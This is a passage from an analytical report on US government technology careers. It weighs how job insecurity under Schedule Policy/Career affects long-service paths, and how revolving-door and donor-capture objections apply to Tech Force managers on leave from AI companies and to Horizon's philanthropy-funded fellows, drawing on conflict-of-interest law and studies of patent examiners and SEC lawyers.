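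Schedule Policy/Career weakens job protection for senior career officials. It covers roughly 8,000 posts, a small share of the federal workforce, but these include the kind of senior, policy-shaping job that makes a long career in government worthwhile. If experienced officials are most useful for stopping bad policies, at-will employment is a particular problem, because officials who fear dismissal have less reason to object.

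The administration argues that officials who shape policy should be accountable to an elected president. Kupor disputes that the 2025 cuts hit the kind of people Tech Force wants. Newhouse (2026) reports in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* that OPM has also told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of external hires be early-career workers. This answers the charge that the government no longer wants technical staff, but it does little to reassure an engineer deciding whether to commit fifteen years, because a hiring goal does not protect people once they are hired.

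Job insecurity matters more when promotion takes longer. If an official has the same chance *p* of losing the job each year, the chance of still having it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares fifteen years of promotion from a junior post with six years for someone who enters at a higher level, perhaps through a fellowship. The risks and times are assumptions.

| Yearly risk of losing the post | Still there after 6 years | Still there after 15 years |
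|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 74% |
| 5% | 74% | 46% |
| 10% | 53% | 21% |

Working up from a junior post is still a reasonable bet if the risk of losing one's job is 2% a year. If the risk is 10%, four in five people who start at the bottom lose their jobs before they reach a senior post, even if promotion is otherwise certain. Greater job insecurity therefore strengthens 80,000 Hours' advice against junior posts more than it weakens the case for long service.

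The table treats a lost job as the end of a career, which is too pessimistic. Dismissed officials can take their knowledge to a congressional committee or a research contractor, and may later return. On 4 December 2026, Walkinshaw announced a bill to speed up the rehiring of IT experts whom the State Department had cut, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would also require a long-term plan for keeping them.

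## Revolving-door and capture objections

Technologists on short government tours often come from companies and often return to them. Critics of this revolving door between government and the companies it regulates or buys from fear that it leads to capture, where a public body serves an outside group's interests instead of the public's. These critics usually combine four separate objections, which apply differently to short tours and long careers.

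| Charge | Short tours | Government careers |
|---|---|---|
| Officials favour a past employer | Applies, most strongly if the old job is waiting for them | Applies to people who join from industry, and probably fades with time |
| Officials favour a hoped-for future employer | Applies to most people, since they know they will soon need a job | Applies to those who plan to leave |
| A donor who pays a fellow's salary steers policy | Applies to outside-funded fellowships | Applies if people the donor helped to bring in stay on |
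| An office comes to depend on outsiders for its expertise | Applies when one temporary expert replaces another | Permanent experts are the usual remedy |

Tech Force is a good test of the charges about employers, and the Horizon fellowship of the charge about donors.

### Company managers in Tech Force

OPM wants experienced managers to lead Tech Force's mostly early-career recruits. LawAI expects these managers to come mostly, perhaps exclusively, from the programme's partner companies, which include OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. OPM was recruiting more than 100 of these managers in March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

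The managers take unpaid leave from their companies, become full-time federal employees for a year or two and can then return to their old jobs. Kupor told reporters at the launch that the managers do not have to sell their shares, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*. They can also keep their restricted stock units, which are shares that a company promises an employee and hands over in instalments. People who leave a technology company normally forfeit the remaining instalments.

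OPM needed legal clearance for this because a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, forbids federal employees to take outside pay for their government work. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, gave that clearance in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). Its lawyers reasoned that the company had awarded the shares for earlier work, before the government job was in view, and would hand them over on the same schedule if the employee took leave for another reason. They were warier of discretionary awards made around the time a company nominates someone, and advised OPM to have companies settle any such awards before choosing nominees.

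The opinion does not find that the arrangement is free of conflicts. OPM had asked the Justice Department's lawyers to assume that recruits would stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company", and had told them that recruits would work on "discrete technology projects and not in policymaking positions". However, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's branch of the programme has promised its young recruits access to "policymaking and national-scale impact". Those recruits need not come from partner companies, but the promise is hard to reconcile with what OPM told the lawyers.

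The lawyers also relied on OPM's statement that the typical recruit was young, fairly inexperienced and on a standard pay package. But an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the decision would probably matter mainly for the managers, who have more shares at stake and more say over a project.

### What the conflict rules cover

The main safeguard, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) explains in *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) that a particular matter can include a regulation that applies only to a particular set of companies, and that supervising the staff who handle a matter counts as taking part. The statute also treats the financial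 interests of an official's current outside employer, and of any company with which the official is negotiating a job, as the official's own.

A manager on leave from OpenAI therefore could not normally help an agency decide whether to buy OpenAI's software, or help write a rule aimed at a handful of AI developers. But the statute does not cover broad policy that affects a large and varied group, so the same manager could work on a privacy rule for the whole economy. It also does not cover an official who only hopes for a job offer from some company next year.

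Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, doubts that recusal is enough. He told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in that administration. Matters affecting one AI company are hard to separate from those affecting others. A contract that goes to Google is one that OpenAI did not get, and advice to use more AI could help every supplier. Recusal broad enough to cover such matters may leave an official unable to do much of the job.

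A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 207, restricts what officials do after they leave. They may never lobby the government on a company's behalf over a specific matter, such as a contract, that they were personally and substantially involved in. Former senior officials also face a one-year "cooling-off" period in which they cannot appear before their old agency for a client. They may still offer "behind-the-scenes" advice, according to *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. Section 207 does not stop anyone from taking a job with a company they dealt with, and most Tech Force recruits are probably too junior for the cooling-off period. CREW complains that it is unclear what safeguards the programme has to ensure alumni comply.

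Some evidence suggests that recent contacts are valuable. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, queries a company's filing, the company may have to amend it. Companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending than those that used other lawyers, according to *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The difference came mainly from lawyers who had recently left the agency. This suggests that familiarity with former colleagues was part of the reason, since skill should not fade so quickly.

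Kupor's position on conflicts has shifted a little. At the launch he said OPM had "run down all the various conflict issues". In April 2026 he told Rogelberg that he would not "dismiss" the risks, but that government had to weigh them against the benefits of having people with different backgrounds (Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*). As an example of a safeguard, he said OPM would not put a former private-sector employee in a position to make a procurement decision. He also argues that nearly anyone the government would want to recruit from industry has deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable" (Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*).

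He is probably right about recruitment. A ban on procurement decisions would also prevent the most obvious favour to a past employer. It would do much less about future employers, because Tech Force's partner companies have agreed to consider its alumni for jobs, and an early-career recruit with no company shares may hope to work for any of them.

The arrangement may also spread. The Justice Department's reasoning is not limited to technology companies. Kupor expects to set up more exchange programmes, and FedScoop reported in November that he plans hiring drives for particular departments.

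Kupor's own investments are also in dispute. In August 2026 CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate whether he had broken section 208 by promoting Robinhood, a share-trading company, as a Tech Force partner while he held its stock. He reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of it in June. An OPM spokesperson said the ethics review had not required him to sell because OPM had no financial relationship with Robinhood.

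### Known moves between AI companies and government

Press reports from 2025 and 2026 document several moves, though they are far from a full count:

- Kupor was managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, before he joined OPM in 2025.
- Amanda Scales, formerly head of talent acquisition at xAI, served as OPM's chief of staff and later returned to help expand Tech Force, according to Rogelberg.
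- In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit, Detachment 201. They included the technology chiefs of Palantir and Meta and Kevin Weil, formerly OpenAI's chief product officer. Three more joined in June 2026, among them Cloudflare's technology chief (Stan (2026), in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*).
- In the other direction, former advisers in the Biden White House have gone to work for an AI company, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*.

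The Detachment 201 case comes closest to the Tech Force problem, because the officers advise the Pentagon on AI while companies represented in the group hold billions of dollars in defence contracts. But none of these moves shows that anyone did a company a favour. To show that, researchers would need to link individual decisions to the employers of the people who made them, as two studies from outside AI have done, with different results.

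### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies US patent examiners. It links more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners do not choose their applications, which are assigned almost at random within each specialist unit, so the researchers could compare how the same examiner treated different firms.

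Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would ordinarily approve 60 of a firm's 100 applications would approve about 68 to 71 if the firm later hired them. The extra patents seem to have been worse, since patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

Examiners' favouritism toward their future employers fits a hope of future work better than admiration for one firm's work, although it does not require an explicit bargain. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that grant rates were also 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the eventual employer's ZIP code, where an examiner who wanted to live in the area might have hoped for a job. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the patent office were not. The favouritism was strongest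 in years when firms were hiring.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, found nearly the opposite. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measured how tough each lawyer had been by the damages collected, whether prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

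SEC lawyers who left for firms specialising in defence against the agency had been tougher enforcers while in government. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a middling firm, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had 28% higher damages, and were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. The researchers favour the explanation that defence firms want expertise, so ambitious lawyers demonstrate it by winning hard cases. But enforcement was weaker on some measures among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many SEC alumni.

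The same study has the only direct evidence here on past employers. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers from private law firms and the rest. That is mildly reassuring about Tech Force, but those lawyers had left their firms rather than taken leave with a job waiting and shares still vesting.

The two studies may not conflict. An examiner can please a firm by saying yes, often with little scrutiny from a supervisor, whereas a trial lawyer shows skill in public against an opponent. The SEC study also could not include cases that lawyers chose not to bring, where a quiet favour would be easiest. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research inconclusive on whether departing staff had weakened the SEC.

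AI work in government includes jobs of both kinds. An engineer who decides whether a company's system meets an agency's requirements is somewhat like a patent examiner. Many examiners also leave after a few years, as people on tours of duty do. A specialist who looks for dangerous flaws in AI models is more like the SEC lawyer, because finding a serious flaw impresses future employers.

Neither study offers much evidence about people who draft AI policy. Several officials usually shape a rule or a bill, it affects many companies at once, and its quality is hard to measure. deHaan and colleagues say that their work does not cover rule-making. The patent study does suggest that recusal from a single company is too narrow, because examiners were also generous to firms that might have hired them but did not. Tabakovic and Wollmann nevertheless caution against treating their results as a case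 for banning such moves, because a ban could deter good recruits and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

### Who pays Horizon's fellows

The donor charge became prominent in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through Horizon, whose first cohort had cost the foundation nearly $3 million. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

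Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation that might benefit their backers, calling this "a conflict of interest". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon seemed intended to mask where the money came from, and called for "full disclosure".

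Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was more worried about the agenda. Open Philanthropy was concerned with catastrophic risks from future AI, which he called "speculative science fiction". He feared the fellows would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing.

Zwetsloot replied for Horizon that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He also said Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Politico asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. He denied that money motivated the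 foundation, and argued that rules on the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

These replies address suspicions of profit better than suspicions of influence, because a donor with nothing to gain financially can still want particular laws. The denial of screening is also a little less clear-cut than it sounds. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview.

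The Senate already has a rule much like Stretton's principle, but it is hard to apply when the money passes through an intermediary. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, but the foundation that funded its first cohort clearly had policy concerns. Skaggs's demand for disclosure is easier to meet, and disclosure would be useful even to people who share the foundation's worries about AI. When a public filing names only Horizon as the fellow's sponsor, readers have to find out for themselves who funds Horizon.

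Politico established who paid for the fellows and how close they were to lawmakers. It did not identify any provision that a senator adopted because of a donor, and the offices that commented on their fellows' work said that members set policy or that senior staff supervised the fellows. A fair test would compare the bills of offices that hosted a fellow with those of offices that asked for one but did not get one. Comparing host offices with Congress as a whole would be misleading, because members already worried about AI are more likely to want an AI fellow.

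### When fellows stay

In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* extended the charge to what happens after the fellowship. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of its supporters worry about catastrophic AI risk. The article described one fellow who had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government, which the Examiner treated as a way for Horizon's influence to last.

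Horizon answered that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions", that its donors and fellows span the ideological spectrum, and that host offices decide what fellows work on. The Examiner's own reporting gives this some support. It counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

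If the Examiner's objection is sound, conversion makes the problem larger. Suppose a donor funds 40 one-year fellowships every year. If nobody stays, 40 people whom the programme selected are in government at any time. If half of them stay for another eight years on average, the number eventually settles at:

*40 × (1 + 0.5 × 8) = 200*

That is five times as many people for the same yearly spending on fellowships. The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any programme that turns fellows into officials. Horizon's supporters count high retention as a success, but these critics object that it lets a donor's choices continue to have an effect after the funding ends.

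However, conversion also weakens the donor's influence over each person. Once an agency pays the salary, the donor cannot withdraw it, and the official's promotion depends on government managers. The official's views may also change over eight years. The seriousness of the objection therefore depends mostly on how a programme selects people. If it favours people with one view of AI, conversion spreads that view through government for years, but if it selects for ability alone, the donor has mainly paid for recruitment.

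Hiring fellows into permanent jobs helps answer the charge that offices depend on outsiders. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices need permanent experts partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and that he hoped for a day when fellowships like Horizon's were "no longer necessary". An office that hosts a new fellow every year but never hires one may be no better at judging a company's claims after ten years.

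Tech Force could create a worse form of dependence, because partner companies supply both managers and training. If the only people in an agency who understand an AI system are on leave from the company that sells it, the agency must either ignore the recusal rule or make decisions about the system without them. Cynthia Brown, CREW's senior ethics counsel, speaking to Nextgov/FCW, asked why the government was replacing a workforce it already had with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer".

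LawAI's proposal to send federal employees to technology companies would give agencies more experienced managers of their own and reduce the need to borrow them from industry. Kupor also wants civil servants to try the private sector for a few years. But the officials who came back would have a past employer in the industry, like managers borrowed from it, and some would have learned how much more the industry pays.
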